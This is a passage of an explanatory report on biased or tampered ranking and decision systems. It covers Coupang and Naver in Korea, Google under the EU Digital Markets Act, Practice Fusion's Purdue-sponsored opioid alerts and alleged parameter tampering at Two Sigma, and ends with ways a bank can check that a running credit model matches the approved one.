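Coupang has since received larger penalties for conduct unrelated to product rankings. The Korea Times reports in *Court suspends $147.74 mil. fine imposed on Coupang for unauthorized user data* (2026) that the privacy regulator fined Coupang 423.6 billion won for a data breach and 201.1 billion won for collecting data on users' online activity without consent. A court has suspended the second fine. In November 2026 the KFTC provisionally fined Coupang and a rival, Woowa Brothers, a combined 631.9 billion won over the terms they imposed on restaurants in food delivery, as Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports in *Woowa Brothers, Coupang face $465 mil. in fines for abusing delivery market*.

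### "All retailers" do it

Coupang's main defence, which it repeated when it sued, is that every retailer recommends and displays its own brands first. Supermarkets put their own brands by the entrance and at eye level. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Files Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission's Fine* quotes the company's argument that uniform rules for display would reduce competition between shops and leave consumers worse off. Many shops also compete with their own vendors. In a KFTC survey of 35 retail brands, 27 sold their own products alongside goods they sold on behalf of others.

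Coupang also pointed out that private brands made up only 5% of its sales, Asia Business Daily reports. But this figure and the comparison with supermarket brands both leave out the goods that Coupang bought and resold. These were more than nine in ten of the promoted products and, together with the private brands, made up about 70% of sales. In its first reaction to the fine, Coupang said that it held large stocks of the resold goods and would struggle to keep offering next-day delivery if it couldn't freely recommend them. This is a plausible commercial reason for promoting them, but it is very different from the objective criteria that Coupang had described to shoppers.

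Unlike a platform that ranks search results, a supermarket doesn't tell customers that the products at eye level are the best liked. The shelf comparison is therefore a good argument for letting a shop favour its own goods, but not for letting it mislead customers about how it ranks them.

Coupang gave a more specific answer on the reviews. It says in Asia Business Daily's *Coupang "Transparent Operation of Employee Reviews, No Manipulation"* that employees wrote only 0.3% of the 25 million reviews of its private brands, and that it did not punish employees for giving one star. Employees in its product-testing programme gave an average of 4.79 stars, slightly below other testers' 4.82.

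The 0.3% figure is a poor measure of the effect on new products, because popular products with thousands of reviews dominate the total. Ten early reviews can help a product become popular but later make up a negligible share of that total. The comparison of ratings is evidence against the claim that employees were unusually generous, but only compared with other testers. Ratings from ordinary buyers of the same products would be a more useful comparison, but Coupang's figures don't include them.

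### The Naver ruling

Coupang sued in the Seoul High Court on 5 September 2024, one day before the deadline. The court partly suspended the KFTC's order while the case continues, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Coupang' Facing Main Trial Against Fair Trade Commission Over 'Ranking Manipulation'*.

Much of the argument since then has been about Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, a comparison-shopping service that lists products from many online malls, and a mall of its own. The KFTC had penalised Naver for adjusting its shopping algorithm several times in ways that moved its own mall's products up the rankings, and the Seoul High Court upheld the decision in 2022. On 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea, in *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

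The judges accepted that Naver had treated sellers in its own mall better than those elsewhere. But they found no law that requires a platform to treat rivals' products as well as its own simply because it is dominant. To prove an abuse of dominance, the KFTC had to show that Naver intended to restrict competition and that there was a concrete risk it would. The judges noted that rival malls' sales had kept growing, that relatively little of their trade came through Naver, and that strong new competitors had entered the market.

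They also objected to how the KFTC had chosen its evidence. Naver had changed its algorithm dozens of times in the period, and the KFTC built its case on five changes that helped Naver's mall. Suppose an honest company makes 40 changes, each as likely to help its own mall as to hurt it, so that about 20 help. An investigator who looks only for helpful changes could find five in almost any company's records. A fairer test would also count the changes that hurt the mall and compare the size of the effects in each direction.

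On deception, the judges held that a company may build its own values and business strategy into a ranking and doesn't have to publish the details. The ranking becomes unlawful if it deceives people in a way that threatens fair competition or their ability to choose sensibly. Naver had told shoppers that its default order combined relevance, popularity and trustworthiness, and it let them sort by price, date or number of reviews. The judges thought ordinary consumers would therefore understand that the top result wasn't simply the best product.

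### What the ruling means for Coupang

The ruling helps Coupang because it rejects a general duty to rank everyone equally. Coupang also explained its default order in general terms and offered other ways to sort. In a legal critique of the Coupang decision, Jung Kim argues that this made ordinary shoppers unlikely to mistake a high rank for high quality. Kim also faults the KFTC for relying on changes in rank and sales without properly analysing differences in product quality.

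However, the KFTC brought its case against Coupang under a ban on deceptively luring away competitors' customers. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* explains that this ban is one of a group of Korean rules that let the regulator act without establishing dominance or rigorously demonstrating harm to competition. The Supreme Court's findings about rival malls' growth are therefore less relevant to the Coupang case than the court's findings about deception.

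On deception, the KFTC can point to differences between the two cases. Naver adjusted how its algorithm scored products. According to the KFTC, Coupang also fixed products in the top three places, which is harder to reconcile with a promise that sales and preferences determine the order. The Naver ruling also didn't involve reviews by employees. Shoppers who understand that a ranking reflects business strategy may still assume that the people writing reviews don't work for the shop.

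The parties argued about the Naver ruling at the seventh hearing, in April 2026, where a Coupang employee also testified (Wooyoung Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over scope of Naver ruling in appeal; employee testifies*). At the June hearing, they interpreted the ruling differently, and the central question was whether a shop's ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality (Wooyoung Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*). The case was still pending in late August 2026 (Money Today, 2026, *"Excessive": Coupang Blocks Korea Fair Trade Commission Investigation with Cancellation Lawsuit*).

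### Google's boxes on the results page

Unlike Korea, the European Union has a rule that forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other firms. The rule is part of the Digital Markets Act, which calls these platforms gatekeepers, and it has applied to Google's parent company, Alphabet, since 7 March 2024. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search was breaking the rule.

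The decision covers nine Google services: shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translations, sports results and games. According to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's test is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the results, other firms offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service better than theirs.

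A search engine can favour its own service over others only if that service is distinct from the search engine itself. The Commission reasoned that a search engine looks through websites in general and returns information from them. A box of hotel offers does more than that if people can filter and compare the offers before booking. A box can also count as distinct because of where its contents come from. Google fills its sports box mainly with data licensed from a particular group of suppliers, so the box isn't the result of searching the web.

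To assess the treatment, the Commission compared the space and functions that Google gives its own services on the results page with those it gives rivals. A search for "play solitaire" brings up an interactive box with a play button and a menu of other games, all programmed by Google. A search for a football result brings up Google's sports box, while Google indexes and ranks outside sports sites such as Germany's Kicker and France's *L'Équipe* in the ordinary way.

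Alphabet argued that the changes it had made by March 2024 already complied with the law, and it made no more in the following year. It also disputed the Commission's view of which outside services are similar to its own, and complained about the procedure. The Commission rejected its arguments, ordered it to end the practices and fined it 460 million euros, or 0.13% of its turnover. News reports often gave a total of 890 million euros, which includes 430 million concerning Google's app store.

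In July 2026 a Swedish court ordered Google to pay the price-comparison site PriceRunner 14.3 billion kronor plus interest, about 1.7 billion euros, for unlawfully favouring its own shopping service over several years, according to *Google ordered to pay Klarna's PriceRunner €1.7 billion over search abuse* (Euronews, 2026). In Britain, new measures require Google to rank its unpaid results objectively, according to *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026).

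### Visible and hidden favour

Google's preference for its own products was visible. Anyone could search for a flight and see which results had filters and prices and which were plain links. Rivals could collect screenshots, and regulators could repeat the searches. Google and the Commission mainly disagreed about how the law applied to those results.

The KFTC alleged that Coupang had hidden its preference inside an apparently neutral list. A shopper could see that Coupang's water came first, but not whether it had earned that place, received a 50% bonus or been fixed there. The regulator needed documents and knowledge of the software to find out. Asia Business Daily's *Life-or-death struggle of 'Gomgom'* reports that the court hearing on suspending the KFTC's order took place in private because Coupang considers its ranking algorithm a core business secret.

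Regulators can't always count on getting this kind of access. In August 2026 Coupang refused an unannounced KFTC inspection in another case and went to court to stop it. Coupang said the law required seven days' notice, while the KFTC said it had skipped the notice because it feared Coupang might destroy evidence.

Neither company used a trigger. Some of Google's boxes appear only after certain searches, but those searches are the normal input that the system has to respond to, as they are at Coupang. Both preferences affected ordinary searches every day, so investigators could observe them repeatedly.

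### Compared with what?

Calling a ranking skewed requires saying what it would have been without the skew. This baseline is hard to choose because products differ in several ways and shoppers want different things.

Suppose a shop scores products out of 100 on price, reviews and delivery. Its own bottled water gets 90, 70 and 90. A vendor's water gets 70, 95 and 60, because it is dearer and slower to arrive but people like it more. The order depends on how much each score counts:

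| How the shop combines the scores | Shop's own water | Vendor's water |
|---|---|---|
| All three count equally | 83 | 75 |
| Reviews count for 70%, price and delivery for 15% each | 76 | 86 |
| As in the row above, with the shop's own score multiplied by 1.5 | 114 | 86 |

A shop could honestly defend either of the first two formulas. The third contains a hidden bonus, but it puts the products in the same order as the first. An outsider who sees the shop's water on top can't tell whether the shop gives delivery a lot of weight or has cheated. Checking thousands of searches would help, because a bonus for the shop's own goods would also lift those that are expensive and slow to arrive. But the outsider would need the products' scores and have to be sure that no legitimate factor was missing.

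The KFTC had a better baseline for part of its case, because the 1.5 multiplier acted on an existing score. An investigator with access to the software could remove the multiplier and see how the order changed. That would measure the multiplier's effect precisely, but wouldn't show that the underlying score was fair. A shop could get a similar result without a separate bonus by giving more weight to something its own goods nearly always have, such as next-day delivery from its own warehouses. Customers value fast delivery, so it would be hard to tell how much of the weight reflected their preferences and how much was added to favour the shop's goods.

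Past promotion also distorts the baseline. If Coupang's water spent two years in first place, it would have sold a lot of bottles, and Coupang says sales are one of its ranking criteria. The water might therefore stay near the top after the promotion was switched off. An auditor who compared the rankings with and without the promotion would find little difference and could wrongly conclude that the promotion had never mattered.

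A platform could partly correct for this by showing products in random order to a small share of shoppers and recording what they buy. That would separate a product's appeal from the advantage of its position. But only the platform can run the experiment, and the reviews shoppers see, including any written by employees, would still affect the results. The experiment also wouldn't measure whether shoppers are pleased with their purchases later.

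Legal rules can avoid some of these problems by requiring a narrower comparison. Under the EU rule, the Commission compares how Google treats its own service with how it treats similar ones, so it doesn't have to find the ideal order for every result. The dispute is then about which services are similar. In a deception case, the regulator compares what a platform does with what it has told people. The KFTC can argue, without knowing which water is best, that a fixed first place contradicts a promise to rank by sales and preferences.

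That approach gives platforms a reason to promise little. The description "relevance, popularity and other factors" fits almost any ranking, including one that favours the shop's own goods. Kim would prefer regulators to encourage platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings instead of imposing heavy fines afterwards. The explanation would need to include whether a product belongs to the platform, and roughly how much that counts, to expose a skew like the one the KFTC alleges. The Naver ruling doesn't require platforms to disclose that kind of business strategy.

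## Practice Fusion: prescribing alerts designed with a drug company

A company that controls a decision model can favour itself or sell favourable treatment to an outsider. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco supplier of medical-records software, took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to build an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

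Practice Fusion admitted the main events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The criminal charges, in the department's *Information* (2020), include further allegations that the company has not admitted.

### Why doctors might trust an alert

Clinical decision support is the part of medical-records software that checks a patient's record against medical rules and gives the doctor information or suggestions. ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* lists ordinary examples, such as showing high blood pressure readings in red, reminding doctors about preventive care and linking to treatment guidelines. An alert is a decision-support message that appears while the doctor is dealing with the patient.

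Doctors know that a drug company's sales representative wants to sell them something, so they can discount the advice. A sponsored alert inside a patient's record doesn't show them that a drug company has an interest in it. It responds to the patient's data and comes from the same software that holds the patient's test results. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government contends that Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts looked like unbiased medical information.

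Practice Fusion generally gave its software to doctors for free and earned part of its revenue from drug companies that paid for alerts. In April 2014 an employee warned in an internal email that using sponsorship money to influence clinical decisions had "legal implications", and contrasted this with displaying a banner advertisement.

### What the sponsor wanted

The court documents call the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". Reuters' sources identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, according to Insurance Journal's *Opioid Kickback Probe Cites OxyContin Maker Purdue Pharma* (2020). Purdue later pleaded guilty.

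Extended-release opioids release their dose slowly and carry greater risks of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. Purdue's leading product was labeled only for severe pain that needed daily, round-the-clock treatment and that other options could not adequately control. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses of it, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to counteract this trend. The companies had earlier discussed a tool to identify patients at risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it. Practice Fusion's sales presentation instead listed the targets as patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids.

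The alert didn't name any of Purdue's products, so a reviewer who searched it for a favoured brand would have found nothing. But Purdue had told Practice Fusion that, with 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, it would gain most from any growth in that market.

Practice Fusion calculated that Purdue would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. In one version of the forecast, the alert would bring in 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. According to the charges, Purdue's staff expected 22,500 patients to switch but a return of only two to one, which they later cut to 1.31 to one. Practice Fusion's forecast implies at least $3,000 per patient and Purdue's about $90, so neither is good evidence of what the alert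 would earn.

### What the marketers changed

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay 815,100 dollars for work on the alert and 144,600 dollars for a study of past data. According to the charges, the money came in equal parts from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products. But a summary of the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs.

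Two weeks into the contract, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The CDC preferred other treatments to opioids, and told doctors who did start a patient on opioids to use immediate-release ones at the lowest effective dose. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but didn't follow it.

Instead, Purdue asked for a list of treatments taken from a medical journal article on opioid abuse, with opioids added. The alert left out the article's warning that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain. It also left out the article's list of risk factors for overdose and addiction, which included extended-release drugs, and the precautions that doctors could take.

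Marketing staff also influenced which patients would set off the alert. According to the charges, Purdue's director of e-marketing, who was not a doctor, helped define chronic pain and had to approve the alert's logic. The director and the marketing team chose the pain questionnaire the alert would recommend. A few days earlier, a Purdue doctor had noted that this questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids.

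The same director worked on the wording, and in January 2016 proposed a box for doctors to tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping to prompt them to reconsider the treatment later. A Practice Fusion sales employee then sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change, despite having no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

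### From a pain score to a prescription

The finished program had three alerts. Suppose a patient comes in with a sprained ankle and rates the pain at five out of ten. The first alert prompts the doctor to record that score. Two months later the patient strains their back and rates the pain at six.

The patient now has two scores of four or more within three months, which sets off the second alert. A diagnosis of chronic pain would also have set it off. The alert suggests the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about how bad the pain is now, on average, and at its worst and least over the past 24 hours.

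The third alert prompts the doctor to make a follow-up plan. It appears after two scores of four or more within four months, or once a patient with chronic pain has completed the questionnaire. The doctor chooses from a menu of ten alphabetical entries, including "Opioid Therapy", which has short-acting and extended-release drugs listed in brackets. The doctor still decides whether to prescribe anything.

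This patient has had two unrelated injuries and has never taken an opioid. Under the CDC guideline, doctors should consider extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain in patients who have already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The menu listed extended-release opioids as prominently as physical therapy and ordinary painkillers.

The alert was a rule written by people rather than a model trained on data. Its bias was constant because it applied to every patient who met the criteria, and nobody could activate it by adding a secret pattern to a record. Doctors could see the alert and its menu, and any pain specialist could have found the problems in an afternoon by comparing the written criteria with the CDC guideline.

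The specialist would not have found the payment, however, and might reasonably have concluded that Practice Fusion was careless or hadn't yet updated its software. Checking the alerts against the criteria could show that the medical advice was bad, but explaining why required the emails and the contract.

### Did doctors prescribe more?

By the end of November 2016 the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. Over the whole period, Purdue paid less than half a cent per alert.

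Practice Fusion admits that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. From this difference, prosecutors calculated that the alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion has not admitted that figure, and under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), it would have to do so only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach.

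The higher rate alone doesn't prove that the alerts had an effect. Doctors who see more patients in pain will receive more pain alerts and also prescribe more opioids. In October 2016, Purdue's marketing staff mentioned a test group and a control group of providers. Comparing the two groups would give much stronger evidence if the companies had assigned providers to them at random.

In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions had generally shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alerts began. This is also weak evidence, because the share of extended-release opioids would rise even if doctors only prescribed fewer immediate-release ones. Practice Fusion also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. That comparison probably understates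 how well the drugs work, since doctors tend to give them to patients whose pain is hardest to treat.

According to the charges, the companies gave a more flattering picture in a symposium poster, which reported that the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But doctors who received the alerts were completing thousands more care plans each month. If the total had risen from 5,000 to 10,000, for example, the number of plans with opioids would have risen from 1,655 to 2,020. The poster did not include an analysis of actual opioid prescriptions or mention the marketing department's role.

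If the alert led to 50,000 extra prescriptions, that would be one for every 4,600 alerts, or about one for every two of the 97,000 providers over nearly three years. No single doctor's prescriptions would have looked unusual. Doctors were also becoming more cautious about opioids, so the alert could have slowed a decline in prescribing without causing a visible rise.

### How investigators found the payment

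The investigation grew out of earlier cases about faulty medical-records software, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. Federal prosecutors in Vermont had helped lead cases against two other suppliers, eClinicalWorks and Greenway Health, which the law firm Covington says were settled in 2017 and 2019. Nothing in the court documents suggests that an unusual pattern of prescriptions started the investigation.

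Practice Fusion didn't volunteer information about the arrangement, even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue, and it repeatedly told them it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company they did not consider it cooperative, and soon afterwards they began to investigate partly in secret. The company began to cooperate only in spring 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to charge it. Steven Mack, a former employee, later pleaded guilty to trying to obstruct the investigation and received a year's probation and a $20,000 fine, according to HHS-OIG's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

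The charges were brought under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids taking payment for recommending products that federal health programmes pay for. The crime was taking money for that purpose, so prosecutors did not have to prove how many prescriptions the alert had caused. Their task was easier than that of a regulator who has to show how a shop would have ranked products without a bonus for its own.

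### Why certification missed it

An outside body had already tested Practice Fusion's product, because doctors could claim federal incentive payments for using certified records software. The tests covered functions such as exporting patient summaries and recording diagnoses in a standard vocabulary. Such tests can confirm that an alert appears when it should, but not that its advice is sound or that nobody has paid to change it. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) describes the case as exposing a weakness in the federal rules for records software.

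The government alleges that Practice Fusion also misled the certifying body about functions the body did test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* accuses the company of claiming that its software could export standard patient summaries when several versions could not, and of disabling the feature after certification. The department's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to keep every version of its code used for certification, which would help a later investigator check for such changes.

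### The settlement and the independent reviewer

On 27 January 2020 the Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay 145 million dollars. About 26.4 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture of the money from Purdue, and the other 118.6 million settled civil claims. Prosecutors agreed to defer two criminal charges for three years and drop them if the company kept to the terms. This was the first criminal case against a supplier of medical-records software.

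The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements with drug companies. The government alleged that sponsors helped choose the guidelines and patient criteria, and in some cases wrote the alerts' text. Practice Fusion did not admit these allegations.

Practice Fusion had to publish the emails, presentations and contracts behind the admitted facts on a public website, with Purdue's name removed at first. It also had to hire an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required this organisation to use medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor and to check that each alert was medically appropriate and commercially neutral. Prosecutors had the final say over which organisation was hired, but Practice Fusion paid for it.

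Independent approval is a good remedy for this kind of skew, because the reviewer knows that a sponsor is involved and can compare a written rule with medical guidelines. But the reviewer depends on the company for information. In August 2021, after the reviewing organisation had resigned, prosecutors accused Practice Fusion of giving it too little access to information and witnesses, leaving some of its expenses unpaid, and failing to replace it. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement. The two sides settled for 200,000 dollars and an extra eleven weeks of supervision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022). The payment equalled eight days of penalties at the original agreement's maximum rate of 25,000 dollars a day. The department's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022) set the company's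 obligations to end on 13 April 2023.

Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020, one of them over its payments to Practice Fusion. Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of the company's extended-release opioids, according to VermontBiz's *Purdue Pharma pleads guilty to felonies related to marketing of prescription opioids*. VermontBiz's *Vermont plays big part in $5 billion fine for Purdue Pharma* reports that a federal court later ordered Purdue to pay a criminal fine of $3.544 billion, though Purdue's crimes went well beyond the alert.

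## Two Sigma: an employee accused of altering investment models after approval

Practice Fusion's managers knowingly sold the bias in its alerts, but prosecutors say an employee at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, secretly changed models after the firm had approved them. They charged the employee, Jian Wu, with fraud in September 2025. Wu had earlier denied responsibility for the losses, and the charges are unproven.

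Two Sigma's models predict prices rather than decide loans, but the case is relevant to lending because a bank also approves a model once and then relies on it for thousands of decisions.

### Why the firm wants forecasts that differ

Two Sigma had about $60 billion in assets and some 2,000 employees in 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023). Its researchers write models that use data to forecast how shares and other investments will perform. By Wu's account, a separate portfolio management and trading group decides which models to use and how much weight to give each one.

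Combining models works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose the firm averages the forecasts of $N$ models, each with a typical error of $\sigma$. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the typical error of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If four models are each typically off by 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by about 5 points when the errors are unrelated and by 10 when they are identical. Averaging a good model with three copies of itself therefore doesn't reduce the error.

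This gives the firm a reason to pay researchers for what their forecasts add to the ones it already has. If it paid for accuracy alone, a researcher could copy the firm's best model and collect a bonus. But paying for originality gives a researcher a reason to disguise a copy. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* describes the alleged conduct as creating a false impression of "unique alpha". Alpha means returns beyond what the market as a whole provides.

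### What Wu allegedly changed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, brought a civil case on the same day as the criminal one. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. He allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

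The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu made these changes after the firm had approved and released the models. It also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform in use. If so, the approval was unreliable from the start, and the later changes would have bypassed even a sound approval.

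Wu could do this without rewriting a model's code. The code reads a set of parameters, numbers that control how it treats the data, and one of these was there to keep a model's forecasts distinct from the rest. A simplified version shows how such a parameter could work. Let $r$ be the model's own forecast for a share and $c$ the forecast that the firm's other models already make. The model then submits

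$$s=r-\lambda c$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the model submits only its addition to the existing forecast. When $\lambda$ is 0, it submits its whole forecast, including the part the firm already has.

Suppose the other models expect a share to rise 2%, the new model expects 2.3%, and the firm buys $10 million of the share for each percentage point in the combined forecast:

| | Approved setting, $\lambda=1$ | Altered setting, $\lambda=0$ |
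|---|---|---|
| Other models' forecast | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| New model's submission | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Combined forecast | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Amount the firm buys | $23 million | $43 million |

The firm has no new information about the share, but it now buys nearly twice as much. It counts the 2% twice because it assumes the new model has removed the overlap.

If the share rises 2%, the firm makes $860,000 instead of $460,000, and if it falls 2%, the firm's loss grows by the same amount. As long as the copied forecasts are right more often than not, the altered model will tend to make money and look like a valuable addition. The firm might then give it more weight and enlarge the position again.

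The SEC alleges that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. Fourteen altered models would not multiply a purchase fourteen times, though, because firms usually limit the size of their positions.

If the allegations are true, an insider tampered with the models without using a hidden trigger. The altered parameters affected the models' forecasts day after day, much as a constant skew would. Wu was the favoured party, but he gained through his pay, not because the models recommended anything of his.

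### Who gained and who lost

Two Sigma told clients in October 2023 that the changes had produced $450 million of gains in some funds and $170 million of losses in others. According to the SEC, the changes caused "at least $165 million" of harm to certain clients, which the firm later repaid. The Journal's headline figure of $620 million adds the gains and losses together, so it measures the total size of the changes in the funds' results rather than the amount clients lost.

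By the firm's figures, the funds as a group came out $280 million ahead, but clients in the losing funds had taken risks that the firm never intended. Zuckerman and Chung report in the Journal that clients bore most of the losses, while the funds that gained included some open to clients and some in which the firm's executives and employees invest. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss* describes the winners only as funds with employees' money in them. The authorities' announcements accuse Wu of inflating his own pay, not of choosing which funds would gain.

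The firm's loss figure is the difference between how the funds did and how they would otherwise have done. A firm that still has the approved parameters can estimate the latter by running the original models over the same months to see what they would have traded. This baseline is clearer than the one an outsider has for a shop's rankings, but it is still an estimate because a large investor's trades can move prices.

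In a court filing, Wu gave his pay as $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office also puts the 2022 figure at about $23 million, while West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) gives $23.5 million. The eightfold rise in one year is suspicious, but it doesn't show how much of the money depended on altered models. The SEC alleges only that "millions of dollars" of his incentive pay came from the fraud.

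### A locked file and an open database

In January 2025, before it charged Wu, the SEC issued an order against Two Sigma itself. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes the weakness the SEC found. Two Sigma kept the code for its live trading models in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. As the models' parameter sets grew, researchers began storing the larger ones in a database called celFS. Researchers and some other staff had full access to celFS, so they could change the parameters of some live models without approval.

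The firm had therefore protected the code but not the numbers that determined what the code did. A bank would make the same mistake if it locked the program that adds up a scorecard's points but kept the points table in a shared spreadsheet.

Two Sigma employees had warned about this weakness. The SEC found that staff knew of it in or before March 2019, more than two and a half years before Wu's first alleged change, and that the firm took over four years to address it. *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*, a comment on the order by the law firm Carlton Fields, treats the case as a warning to any firm whose employees can access the models behind its investment decisions. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle the SEC's claims, on top of the $165 million it had repaid to funds and accounts, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged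 With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

The firm's top executives learned of the changes in the summer of 2023, because some models had become more correlated with each other than expected. Copying raises correlation even while the copies are making money, so a check for unusual losses could have missed the problem for much longer.

Zuckerman and Chung wrote in October 2023 that Wu had made the changes in two stages over the previous year, but the SEC's later account covers 21 months. If the SEC is right, the firm ran altered models for well over a year before its executives noticed.

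According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Wu responded to the discovery by making more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. If so, he could still change the live parameters after the firm had found the tampering. A firm that suspects tampering should copy the parameters and withdraw everyone's access to them before it questions anyone.

### Wu's defence

In December 2023, Wu asked a New York state court to make Two Sigma name the people who had talked to investors and journalists about him. He planned to bring defamation claims against them, which the firm called frivolous. The case ended in 2024, and Two Sigma fired him the same year.

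In the filing, Wu said he had built models but had no part in deciding whether to use them or how to weight them. He said researchers often changed models already in use to fix technical problems, update data or make them more efficient, and that no formal policy required approval. He blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls", which he linked to a long feud between its two founders. A person close to the situation told the Journal that Wu had adjusted the models' calibration but not the models themselves.

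The SEC's order supports Wu's complaint about the controls, since staff could change some live parameters without approval. But the fraud charges also depend on deception, and a researcher who was free to update a parameter could still commit fraud by presenting copied forecasts as original. A court would have to decide what Wu knew and what he told the firm. If prosecutors could prove that he tried to hide the changes, that would be important evidence.

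The distinction between calibrating a model and altering it helps Wu less. In the example above, changing one number from 1 to 0 nearly doubles the firm's position without changing the code. Aaron Brown, an experienced quantitative investor who had no knowledge of the case, told the Journal that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change. The distinction might still be relevant to Wu's intent, because researchers recalibrate models for many innocent reasons.

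Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and each count carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. In the civil case, the SEC wants him to give up the alleged gains with interest, pay a penalty and leave the investment-advice industry. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025, and news outlets have not reported an arrest, a plea or a trial since then.

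### The approved version and the running version

A bank's approval covers the version of a credit model that its reviewers tested, but applicants get their decisions from whatever version is running that day. The running version includes the model's code, its scorecard points or decision trees, the cut-off score, the software that prepares each application for scoring and, with a model such as TabPFN, the labelled records it reads for each decision. Lowering the cut-off for one branch from 620 to 580 changes who gets a loan there, even though the reviewers' report is still accurate about the model they tested.

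An insider could also add a real backdoor at this stage. One line in the preparation software could raise the score of anyone who gives a secret combination of answers, and it would work every time. Nobody has accused Wu of this, but a person with uncontrolled access to a lender's live system could do it in minutes.

A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents, can reveal such changes. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. The reviewers record the fingerprints of everything they approved, and the bank's system recalculates them before it scores any applications. The check must include the parameters, because a fingerprint of the code alone would not have changed when somebody edited celFS. The bank also needs to keep the recorded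 fingerprints where the modellers can't alter them.

The bank can also rerun the approved version on applications it has already decided. The approved version should reproduce every score, so any difference needs an explanation, whereas a challenger model's scores may differ from the deployed model's for legitimate reasons. The bank should rerun all the applications if it can. If 20 applicants out of 100,000 used a trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. Rerunning all 100,000 would expose all 20, provided the stored applications are accurate, and takes little computing for a tree-based model.

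Both checks only compare the running model with the approved one, so they would miss a backdoor that a dishonest supplier had put in before the bank approved the model. They would also miss a model that passed review on misleading test data.

Legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, and Wu was right that people who maintain models sometimes need to fix them quickly. A bank can have a second person approve each change, or review an urgent one the next day. The reviewer has to test how the change affects decisions, because a dangerous edit may change only one number in a table of thousands.

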